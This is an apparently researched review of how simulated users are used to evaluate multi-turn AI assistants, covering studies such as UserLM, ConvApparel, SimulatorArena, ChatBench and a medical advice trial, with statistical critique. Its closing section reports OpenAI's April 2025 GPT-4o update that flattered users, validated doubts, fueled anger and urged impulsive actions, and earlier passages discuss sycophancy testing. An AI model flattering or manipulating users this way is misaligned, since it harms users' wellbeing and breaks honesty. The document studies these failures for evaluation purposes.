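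The researchers then repeated part of the "Lost in Conversation" experiment with 65 math and programming tasks. GPT-4o was always the assistant, and each simulated user attempted each task ten times. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of the tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues conclude that the more realistic user revealed weaknesses in the assistant.

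### Realism or incompetence

A simulated user can lower an assistant's score by behaving like a real person or by playing the part badly. The results for the two kinds of task suggest that the second explains much of the drop:

| | Math, GPT-4o as user | Math, UserLM | Programming, GPT-4o as user | Programming, UserLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the user revealed | 97.1% | 76.5% | 79.1% | 76.6% |
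| Conversations in which the user added demands | 0.5% | 40.2% | 1.1% | 45.5% |
| Tasks the assistant solved | 85% | 46% | 70% | 63% |

The assistant needed every fact in a math problem to solve it. If the user never mentions that Jay's snowballs melt, the assistant can reach the correct answer of five hours only by luck. UserLM left out almost a quarter of the facts in the math problems, and the assistant's score fell by 39 points. In programming, the two users revealed about the same share of the facts, and the score fell by only 7 points. The overall scores imply that roughly 20 of the 65 tasks were math problems, so less than a third of the tasks accounted for about 70% of the drop.

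UserLM also added demands that were not in the original task, such as avoiding certain built-in functions. Real users do this too, but the answer key stayed the same, so an assistant could be marked wrong for doing what the user asked.

The researchers discarded messages of more than 25 words, because longer ones tended to give away the whole problem, and prevented UserLM from ending the conversation. The lower score therefore comes partly from UserLM's training on human behavior and partly from filters that forced it to reveal the task gradually.

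The omissions may still be realistic, since people often leave out details too. But a person who knows that the snowballs melt might object to an answer of three hours, whereas a small model may no longer be using that fact. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need people to attempt the same tasks. They could also rescore only the conversations in which UserLM's messages included every necessary fact. If the assistant still did much worse, omitted facts could not be the reason.

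UserLM's low User-Sim Index on τ-bench, where the customer has to follow detailed instructions, is another reason for caution.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta that checks for this kind of failure before scoring the agent. A program extracts the requests and facts from a recorded customer conversation. The simulated customer has to express every original request and add none, and it can answer a question only if the real customer's information contains the answer. Repeated runs with an unchanged agent should also give about the same scores. Luo and Gao don't claim that a simulated customer that passes these checks is equivalent to a real one, but the checks would have flagged UserLM's missing facts and extra demands.

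### Profiles and information that has to be earned

Another approach is to give a ready-made model a more realistic description of the user. In RealUserSim, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2026, a language model reads real conversations and writes a profile of each user. According to *CUEing User Simulators*, a profile contains demographic details, instructions about behavior and examples of the person's messages. A benchmark can then draw profiles at random to represent many kinds of user, which should provide more variety than a single generic prompt. But the model still receives the profile as written instructions, and the results for realsim's detailed identities show that a model can overuse personal details in its prompt.

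Some simulators also follow rules about when to reveal information. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), a simulated user who wants help with a piece of writing has a set of notes and reveals only the smallest fact that answers the assistant's question. An assistant that asks good questions therefore learns more than one that starts writing immediately.

*CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional support, makes the assistant earn the user's trust. The user's private information has three levels, from superficial to deeply personal. For example, a user might start by saying they sleep badly and mention a death in the family only after several sympathetic replies. Hidden rules control five steps toward fuller disclosure, and each step requires genuine empathy. If the assistant judges, lectures or rushes the user, the user quickly loses trust, withdraws, and is slow to trust the assistant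 again.

This design makes the simulated user's openness depend on the assistant's behavior, which a script can't do. It also gives the benchmark a second score for how far the assistant got. But the rules come from psychological theories of how people build relationships, and real people may open up or withdraw at different points. Some people confide in a chatbot immediately, and others never do. The rules also depend on recognizing empathy correctly. If a kind but blunt reply counts as lecturing, the simulated user will withdraw when a person might not have. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that the main studies of simulator realism, including those on τ-bench and UserLM, contain no evidence about emotional companionship.

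### Resembling people without reacting like them

Comparing how often real and simulated users push back overall doesn't show whether they push back against the same kinds of replies. Suppose real users push back against 20% of replies that contradict them and 8% of replies that agree with them. If the two kinds are equally common, the overall rate is 14%. A simulator that pushes back against 14% of replies at random, regardless of their content, would match that rate.

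*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* tested this with about 1,800 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Each simulator received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. An LLM judge then decided whether the message disputed what the assistant said.

| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference, in points |
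|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Luna pushed back equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with it. Opus did react to disagreement, but overall it pushed back about twice as often as people did. The Claude models' figures come from only 200 conversations, so their differences are uncertain.

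Luna reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21% of the time when another model judged the assistant's position correct and 49% of the time when that model judged the position incorrect. Real users pushed back 19% and 24% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

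This matters for tests of sycophancy because a user like Luna would push back mostly when the model was wrong and should change its answer.

When Luna was given examples of how three real users had replied in similar situations, its pushback rate fell to about 24%, closer to the human level. However, the rate was still nearly the same after challenges as after endorsements.

The size of Luna's shortfall is less certain. After challenges, Luna often wrote something like "I meant...", which the judge didn't count as pushback. In about half of the examples checked, Luna was insisting on the same point. Counting those as pushback would reduce the shortfall from 12 points to between 5 and 8. The conversations were also selected for clear challenges. In a random sample of challenges, real users pushed back only 8–10% of the time.

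Logs are also limited as evidence of how users react to being challenged, because assistants don't challenge users at random. Users who hold unusual beliefs may be more likely both to be challenged and to argue, so the difference in reactions among real users may not be entirely due to the assistant's reply. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning each person an assistant.

### ConvApparel: people and a deliberately bad assistant

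In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment at Google. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes and shoes with a chatbot and collected 4,146 conversations. They randomly assigned a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad assistant. Its product search worked poorly, and it was prompted to misinterpret occasional words, ask about irrelevant details and offer fun facts. For example, it told one shopper who wanted black heels for a wedding that brides in some cultures wear black shoes as a sign of commitment until death.

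Comparing simulated conversations with recorded human ones is the most direct test of whether simulated users respond to pressure as people do. If people lose patience with a bad assistant but simulated users remain polite, a benchmark that relies on simulated users will overrate bad assistants.

After each conversation, participants reviewed each turn and marked how they had felt. Satisfaction fell from 0.38 with the good assistant to 0.23 with the bad one, and frustration rose from 0.06 to 0.16. People accepted recommendations 10.8% less often, but this difference was not statistically significant. Even with a deliberately bad assistant, most people did not report frustration. In their own account of the project, also titled *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) mention that participants knew they were testing a prototype that might perform poorly. Real customers might therefore be less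 forgiving.

The researchers built three simulated shoppers from Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which told it, among other things, to write briefly and to leave if it became too annoyed. The second was also given the three most similar human conversations at every turn. The researchers fine-tuned the third on the human conversations. In the main test, the human conversations used for the second and third shoppers were all with the good assistant, but the shoppers then talked to the bad one.

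The table compares the simulated shoppers with the people who met the bad assistant. Each number is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 70% of people but only 20% of simulated shoppers had finished by the third turn, the statistic for the number of turns would be at least 0.5. The last column compares two groups of people who met the good assistant.

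| Measure | Prompt only | With examples | Fine-tuned | People and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 | 0.033 |
| Words written | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 | 0.045 |
| Recommendations accepted | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Recommendations rejected | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.029 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.079 |

The simulated shopper given examples was closer to people than the prompted shopper on 10 of 11 measures, and the fine-tuned shopper was closer on 9. With a bad assistant, both became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. This is encouraging because neither had seen how people treat a bad assistant. The prompted shopper stayed unnaturally patient despite its instructions.

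However, the statistics in the table measure how closely the simulator resembles people under one condition, not how its behavior changes between the good assistant and the bad one. A simulated shopper that accepted few recommendations from either assistant could match the people who used the bad one without having reacted to the difference. A stricter test would subtract the change in people's behavior from the change in the simulator's, as the WildChat study of pushback did.

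Small differences between the simulators also mean little. A simulated shopper fine-tuned on conversations with both assistants matched people talking to the bad assistant less closely on 8 of the 11 measures than one fine-tuned only on conversations with the good assistant. Training on relevant conversations is unlikely to make a simulator worse, so much of this difference may come from chance in training or sampling.

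The evidence on frustration is also limited because simulated shoppers have no feelings to report, so an LLM judge had to infer frustration from the text. Its ratings correlated only weakly with how frustrated the participants said they had felt (a Kendall's tau of 0.17), and other people reading the same conversations did no better (0.12). The judge and the human readers agreed with each other much more (0.49). The simulators may therefore seem frustrated to a reader in the same situations as people do, but people who felt frustrated often didn't show it in writing.

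A separate classifier distinguished human conversations from simulated ones with 99% accuracy, and it gave all three simulators an average score of 0.004 out of 1 for resemblance to people. Even a simple classifier based on single words and word pairs was 92% accurate. The two better shoppers were therefore easy to recognize as simulations, even though they reacted roughly as people did. After GPT-6 Luna was given real examples, its overall rate of pushback moved closer to people's, but its reactions did not.

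ConvApparel used only one kind of bad assistant, in one kind of shop, so a simulator that reacts correctly to fun facts about shoes may still be too patient with an assistant that repeats itself or confidently gives wrong answers.

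## Do scores with simulated users predict results with people?

The τ-bench experiments did not settle whether scores with simulated users predict how well people will do with different assistants. Two large studies collected comparable results from people and simulated users but reached opposite conclusions. One, on tutoring and writing, recommends simulated users as a practical alternative to people. The other, on medical advice, found that results with simulated users did not predict the problems that arose with people.

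### Tutoring and writing against medical advice

For SimulatorArena, Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between people and nine assistants. In about half, the assistant tutored someone through a fairly hard math problem, and in the rest it helped someone write an email, a blog post or a creative piece. People chose their own problem or topic, spent more than 20 minutes on average, and rated the interaction from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the same users with the same assistants, and a GPT-4o judge rated those conversations.

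With a simple prompt, the simulated students wrote about 90 words per message, while people wrote 16. The researchers therefore gave the simulator a profile of each user, which could cover their writing style, how they reacted to feedback, how well they understood the math and what they wanted in a document. In tutoring, profiles of interaction style raised the rank correlation with people's ratings from 0.61 to 0.77. In writing, full profiles raised it from 0.55 to 0.70, but telling the simulator only how long the user's messages should be worked just as well (0.71).

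A simulated conversation with a profile cost about 10 cents, less than 3% of the cost of a human one. But the researchers spent about $50,000 on model calls across all their experiments and only about $10,000 on people, so the saving depends on reuse.

The medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), was a randomized trial at Oxford. It gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of a health problem to treat as their own. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all available in 2024. A control group could use anything they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website. All participants then chose a level of care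 and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was relevant.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran the experiment again with GPT-4o playing the patients.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
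| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right care about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The simulated patients reproduced roughly half the drop in naming conditions and none of the drop in choosing care.

### What the correlations in SimulatorArena cover

Dou and colleagues report rank correlations at three levels of detail. The correlations of 0.77 and 0.70 come from 27 groups, each containing one assistant's conversations about math problems of one difficulty or documents of one type.

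| | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, no profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Tutoring, interaction style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Writing, no profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Writing, full profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The researchers focus on the groups because they are less noisy than single conversations and more detailed than nine averages. But a developer choosing an assistant needs the last column, where the two tasks give very different results. The correlation over 27 groups also reflects both problem difficulty and tutor quality. If people and simulated students both give lower ratings when the problem is hard, the correlation will rise even if the simulated ratings don't distinguish good tutors from bad ones.

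The groups are small, with about 16 conversations each, and each assistant accounts for three groups. Even if the groups were independent, a correlation of 0.77 over 27 groups would have a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.89. The improvement over the simulator without profiles is more certain, since it was statistically significant in both tasks.

The profiles may also give away how the real conversations went, because GPT-4o wrote each one after reading the conversation that the simulator then had to predict. If a student with a confusing tutor kept asking for examples and became frustrated, the profile might describe someone who often seeks clarification and shows frustration. The simulated session would then probably go badly too, partly because the profile included details from the original session. A company with a new assistant has no such conversations to build profiles from. A fairer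 test would build a person's profile from a conversation with one assistant and use it to predict their rating of another.

This objection does not apply to the study's best result, which came from simulated students without profiles. They ranked the nine tutors almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.97. Adding profiles lowered the correlation to 0.88, but that drop reflects only a few tutors changing places and is probably due to chance. Profiles did help the simulator match people's ratings in more detail.

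More realistic messages did not reliably produce better predictions either. In tutoring, the judge found simulated students hardest to tell from people when they were given a writing-style profile and a target message length. Scores with these students had a correlation of 0.63 with results from people over the 27 groups, compared with 0.77 for students given interaction style alone.

### Averages and single cases

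The correlations for single conversations are low partly because people rate the same assistant differently. In SimulatorArena, 34 pairs of people happened to work on the same problem with the same assistant. Their ratings differed in 85% of the pairs, and by more than a point in 56%. A simulator given only the problem and the assistant could not predict both ratings when they differ.

Averaging removes much of this variation. Suppose real differences between assistants account for a share v of the variation in single ratings, and a simulator captures those differences perfectly but nothing else about a conversation. If simulated ratings vary as much as human ones, the expected correlation between averages of m conversations is approximately

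r = v / (v + (1 − v)/m).

With v = 0.1, the correlation is 0.10 for single conversations and 0.85 for averages of 50, so the same simulator would look nearly useless in the first analysis and excellent in the second.

Bean and colleagues worked at the more detailed level. For each model, they fitted a line that predicts people's success rate in a scenario from the simulated patients' success rate. A slope of 1 would mean that a difference between two scenarios in simulation corresponds, on average, to an equal difference with people. A slope of 0 would mean that the simulation provides no information about which scenarios people find hard. These are the slopes with their 95% intervals:

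| Model | Choosing care | Naming a condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Each line is fitted to only ten scenarios, so the intervals are wide. For Command R+, the interval for the slope for choosing care runs from −0.18 to 0.58. But all six intervals lie well below 1.

The slopes for choosing care are weaker evidence against the simulation than they look. There were 30 combinations of model and scenario, with ten simulated patients in each, and in 26 of them either all ten patients chose the right care or none did. People's success rates are rarely so extreme, and this difference alone flattens the line. If people chose correctly 65% of the time where simulated patients always did, and 32% of the time where they never did, the slope would be only 0.33, even though the simulation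 had separated the easier scenarios from the harder ones. There is no sign that the simulation separated them for naming conditions.

Averaging over conversations helps in tutoring, but it does not correct the medical simulation. It removes errors that vary from one conversation to the next, whereas a simulated patient that is consistently better than people at using advice will inflate every average. In the trial, simulated patients' overall success rates were too high by at least 13 percentage points for choosing care and 26 for naming conditions. The trial tested only three assistants, so it also could not show whether simulated patients would rank assistants correctly.

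### Simulated users compared with no user at all

A simulated user is worth including only if it predicts people's results better than testing the model alone does. In the medical trial, it did not better predict how often, on average, people chose the right care.

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, made this comparison for exam questions. They had people answer 396 multiple-choice MMLU questions in math, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Participants could ask the model whatever they liked and earned 10 cents for each correct answer. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations.

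They then built a simulated user from GPT-4o, which received the question, wrote a first message, and at each later turn either continued the conversation or gave its final answer. One version used only a prompt. They trained another on the human conversations about 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows how well each method, including an earlier prompt-based simulator called IQA-EVAL, predicted people's success rate on individual questions.

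| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Prompted simulator | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| IQA-EVAL | 0.50 | 0.43 | 18 points | 22 points |
| Trained simulator | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

Neither prompted simulator predicted results with people clearly better than testing the model alone, and for Llama both did worse. With the prompted version of the new simulator, every simulated user got the right answer on far too many questions, much like the all-or-nothing results in the medical trial. Chang and colleagues emphasize that training the simulator raised the correlation by 22 to 26 points out of 100. The gain over testing the model alone was smaller, at 14 points for GPT-4o and only 4 for Llama.

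The model-alone figures come from giving the model the question and answer options and letting it reply freely. A common alternative is to restrict the reply to a single letter, but scores obtained that way had correlations of only 0.30 and 0.21 with people's results. Researchers who compare a simulated user with that weaker baseline will therefore overestimate how much the simulator improves prediction.

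Training on human conversations clearly helped, but the test was favorable. The new questions came from the same five subjects, the people came from the same study, and the assistants were the same two models. The experiment did not test predictions for a model that nobody has talked to yet, which are what a developer needs.

### How far apart the assistants are

On SimulatorArena's writing task, scores with simulated users correlated poorly with people's ratings across nine assistants, but people rated most of the assistants about the same. Seven averaged between 8.45 and 8.82 out of 10, while Microsoft's two small Phi-3 models averaged 7.45 and 5.92. With 51 conversations per assistant, the order of the top seven is probably mostly chance. For example, people rated the small Llama 3.1 8B above GPT-4o.

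The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Rank correlation, which was 0.37 with full profiles, gives the meaningless order of the seven similar assistants as much weight as the real gap below them. Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, was 0.93, but one very bad assistant can produce a high Pearson correlation almost by itself. The simulation identified the assistant that people disliked, but the data can't show whether it would have ordered the others correctly.

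Chang and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between assistants can also narrow when people use them. GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate than Llama, but the gap shrank to 9 points when people used the models, or 5 when they had first tried the question themselves. People often left out information that GPT-4o needed, and they caught some of Llama's mistakes, which were more frequent. On questions with enough data, people using GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57% and better on 15%. People using Llama did worse than the model alone on 39% and better on 44%. A company that relied on the 25-point gap might pay for a large model when a small one would serve its users nearly as well.

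People's reactions are much easier to predict when researchers make the assistants very different from one another. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants for 14 humanlike behaviors in five-turn conversations with a simulated user. In one conversation, the user says they get anxious at parties, and the assistant replies that it finds deep breaths helpful, as if speaking from experience. For nine of the 14 behaviors, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn, so a single-message test would have missed them.

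To see whether these measurements match people's impressions, the researchers had 1,101 people talk to Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. They randomly assigned each person to a version prompted to show many humanlike behaviors or one prompted to show few. On a five-point scale of how human the chatbot seemed, people gave the first version an average of 4.0 and the second 3.25.

The published test statistics imply about a 71% chance that a randomly chosen user of the humanlike version gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group, with ties counted as half. The researchers also measured how much people described the chatbot as a person when using their own words. On that measure the chance was 52%, barely above the 50% expected if the version had no effect, although the difference was statistically significant.

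Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that their evaluation predicts human perceptions. Their experiment supports this for two versions of one model, which the researchers had deliberately made different. It doesn't show that the benchmark would rank commercial assistants correctly, because the four they tested had similar results in simulation and participants talked only to versions of one of them.

A newer test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), uses Claude Sonnet 5 as the simulated user for up to six turns. Its developers had another model check whether repeated conversations covered each scenario's goals. As with Luo and Gao's checks at Meta, passing this check shows only that the simulated user follows its instructions.

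### MT-Bench and the Chatbot Arena ranking

MT-Bench has no simulated user, but researchers have compared its scores with the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 over 20 models, and *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports 0.83 over nine models.

Despite these high correlations, MT-Bench could not confidently tell most pairs of models apart. Li and colleagues took the 190 pairs formed by twenty models and counted those in which the two models' 95% intervals did not overlap. Arena's votes separated 86% of the pairs, and MT-Bench separated 23%, or about 43 pairs.

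The agreement also has little to do with multi-turn conversation. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Arena conversations averaged 1.3 turns in January 2024, so at least 70% of them must have ended after one turn. Visitors who continue may do so only because they can't yet choose a winner, rather than to finish a piece of work.

Li and colleagues built a test called Arena-Hard-Auto from 500 user messages, leaving out every multi-turn conversation. Its rank correlation with Arena was 0.93, and it separated 87% of model pairs. Its messages came from Arena itself, which gave it an advantage. Still, this single-turn test matched Arena's votes better than MT-Bench did, so agreement with Arena is weak evidence that MT-Bench's second question measures anything useful.

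Arena's voters also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that their standards have been rising. If so, a benchmark score that once indicated satisfied users may no longer indicate that, even if the benchmark still ranks models correctly.

### What the user does with the answer

Simulated users can match people's ratings more easily when those ratings depend mainly on what the assistant produces. In SimulatorArena's writing task, people rated the finished document as well as how the conversation went. With full profiles, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings of the document was 0.81 over the 27 groups and 0.90 over the nine assistants, compared with 0.37 for ratings of the conversation.

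In tutoring, success depends on the student. Dou and colleagues later tested 18 assistants with a fixed set of profiles, so a profile could not reveal how well a particular assistant had done. This table compares the results for seven of the assistants with those from the human conversations:

| Assistant | Rating, people | Rating, simulation | Correct answers, people | Correct answers, simulation |
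|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.41 | 8.84 | 78% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | 65% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 | 70% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | 50% | 46% |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 | 79% | 51% |

Ratings from people and simulated students rank all seven assistants in the same order, although the simulation used a later version of GPT-4o and the orders might not match exactly across all nine. For correct answers, the rank correlation is about zero. People disliked Phi-3 medium as a tutor but solved more problems with it than with any other assistant, while simulated students solved only half.

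The correct-answer rates have margins of about 13 points either way, and people had chosen their own problems, so most of the mismatches could be chance. But the results for individual conversations were weak too. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the simulation with interaction-style profiles scored 0.67 at predicting whether each student would succeed. A simulator that solved a random two-thirds of the problems, about the same share as people solved, would score about 0.50.

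In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues could tell at which stage the right answer was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, compared with about 95% when they received the full scenario. So roughly a quarter of the cases went wrong before the model suggested a relevant condition. People then named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases, so about half of the models' correct suggestions didn't make it into the final answer.

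The earlier loss came largely from what people told the model. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

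The later loss came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of them were relevant. People's final lists contained 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. A simulated patient based on GPT-4o has an advantage at this step, because the model keeps its medical knowledge even when the prompt tells it to have none.

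The scoring may also have exaggerated the gap. A model that lists five conditions has five chances to include a relevant one, and people rarely named more than one or two. Low effort probably does not explain the whole gap, because members of the control group did the same task for the same pay and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Chang and colleagues found a different pattern with exam questions. They examined over 300 conversations in which GPT-4o would have answered correctly on its own but the person got the question wrong. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it often failed because the person had asked a related question instead or left out a necessary detail. Recognizing a correct option in a multiple-choice test is presumably easier than choosing between possible illnesses. A simulator for exam questions mainly has to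 imitate how people ask, while one for medical advice also has to imitate how they judge the reply.

Both the people and the simulated patients in the trial worked from descriptions that doctors had prepared. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that such descriptions skip an important step, in which a patient turns vague discomfort into a medical problem, usually with the help of a doctor's questions. Real patients might therefore do worse than the participants, but they might also do better, because they can feel their symptoms and have more reason to ask again.

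The three models are now old, and no published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with people and newer models. Tests of newer systems have used messages written by researchers or doctors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases to test a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, and found that it recommended insufficiently urgent care in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that changing the question format shifted their average results by about six points. Newer models may ask better questions that bring out symptoms people forget to mention, but these written tests cannot measure whether people would then act on the advice.

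## Evidence from deployed systems and long use

Most of the tests described so far use short conversations (MultiChallenge stops at ten turns), but some people talk to a chatbot for dozens of turns or return to it every day. The model that does best in a short test may not be the best one for them.

Suppose model A has a 2% chance of failing at each turn, while model B has a 0.5% chance at each of the first ten turns and a 4% chance at each later turn. The share of conversations without a failure after n turns is 0.98ⁿ for A. For B, it is 0.995ⁿ up to the tenth turn and 0.995¹⁰ × 0.96ⁿ⁻¹⁰ after that.

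| Turns | A, free of failure | B, free of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 20 | 67% | 63% |
| 50 | 36% | 19% |

B is ahead through turn 17 and behind from turn 18. B would rank first on a ten-turn test, and nobody could predict the reversal from the results, because B's risk is the same at turn 10 as at turn 1. But if B's risk stayed at 0.5% per turn, 78% of its 50-turn conversations would have no failures, and the ten-turn test would have understated its lead.

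To find out which case holds, researchers need the risk at each turn, which is the share of conversations failing at that turn out of those that have not yet failed. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measures this risk for models that start with a correct answer and then face repeated challenges, but for at most eight rounds. A longer test could distinguish the cases with 100 conversations per model, since A would fail about 15 times between turns 11 and 20, and B about 32 times.

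The average risk can also change even if the risk within each conversation stays constant. Suppose half of all conversations are hard, with a 10% risk of failure at every turn, and the other half carry no risk. The average risk is 5% at the first turn but only about 1% at the twentieth, because most of the hard conversations have already failed. Researchers therefore need to run the same mix of tasks with every model.

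### Tests that run for dozens of turns

Very few studies directly compare a ranking from a short test with the ranking after 50 or more turns. *SEQUOR* comes closest. It gives 11 models a series of 50 prewritten requests, along with rules such as never using pronouns, and checks whether each reply follows the rules. Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns with one rule, and by 38% with three rules from the start.

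In the version where rules were added or replaced at random, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-235B were the only models that stayed above 70% throughout. They lost 9% and 13%, compared with an average loss of 27%. Longer conversations therefore seem to have widened the strongest models' lead.

When a new rule replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, so the number of turns was not the only cause of the decline. Models seem to have had trouble with rules that were many messages old, although accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than at the start. A test that states a new rule every few turns could therefore miss much of the decline, even if it runs for 50 turns.

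Shorter tests give mixed results on whether rankings hold:

- In *CoReflect* (2026), large and small models were indistinguishable in short conversations, but the large ones did better in longer ones.
- In *ThReadMed-QA*, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 17.0 points on the first patient question to 8.8 on the third. Claude Haiku fell from 72.3 to 47.3 over the same questions, which is below the 50.2 that GPT-4o scored on the second.
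- In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, the order of 11 models stayed the same in shorter and longer conversations. But only 38 of the 200 conversations had more than six turns, and none had more than 11.

*One Battle After Another* (2025) reports that a more patient simulated user widens the differences between models. When the user tolerated more failures before leaving, GPT-5's lead over Llama-4-Maverick grew from 5.01 turns to 11.90. But this comparison scores models by conversation length, and the extra patience roughly doubled that length for every model, which accounts for most of the increase in the lead.

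*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 trials in which a model could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Models took the small reward at the first step in 6.2% of trials and at some point in 17.6%. The average risk of taking it after the first step was therefore only about 0.7% per step, so a very short test would greatly overstate the later risk. This is the opposite of model B, but the task involved no user and is very different from ordinary conversation.

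*Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) reports differences between three speech models that a short test would have missed. Raon-SpeechChat behaved more like model B. Its average conversation quality fell from 4.62 in the first minute to 1.03 in the last, and the decline became prominent only in the final two to three minutes. PersonaPlex fell from 4.90 to 1.08, but more gradually. MiniCPM-o 4.5 stayed above 4 in the sessions that could still be scored, but became less responsive.

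Long conversations do not make every behavior worse. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play characters such as a vampire in conversations of more than 100 turns, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and added the same test questions after each cut. This takes much less computation than holding a new long conversation for every question, and the history contains the model's own replies.

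The models gradually dropped their characters and behaved more like ordinary assistants. They also refused more harmful requests over time, because playing a character had made them less safe at the start. The conversations fit well within each model's context window, so the models had not run out of room for the character's description. The main results are averages over all seven models, so they show how behavior changes but not whether the models' ranking changes.

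### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and started withdrawing the update the next day.

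The model had generally done well in OpenAI's automatic tests of its behavior. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who received it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' positive reactions. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy.

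A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first explanation for the model's sycophancy. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI recognized the problem after about two days of monitoring, so a short test designed to detect sycophancy might well have caught it, even though the company's explanation might suggest that its tests were too short.

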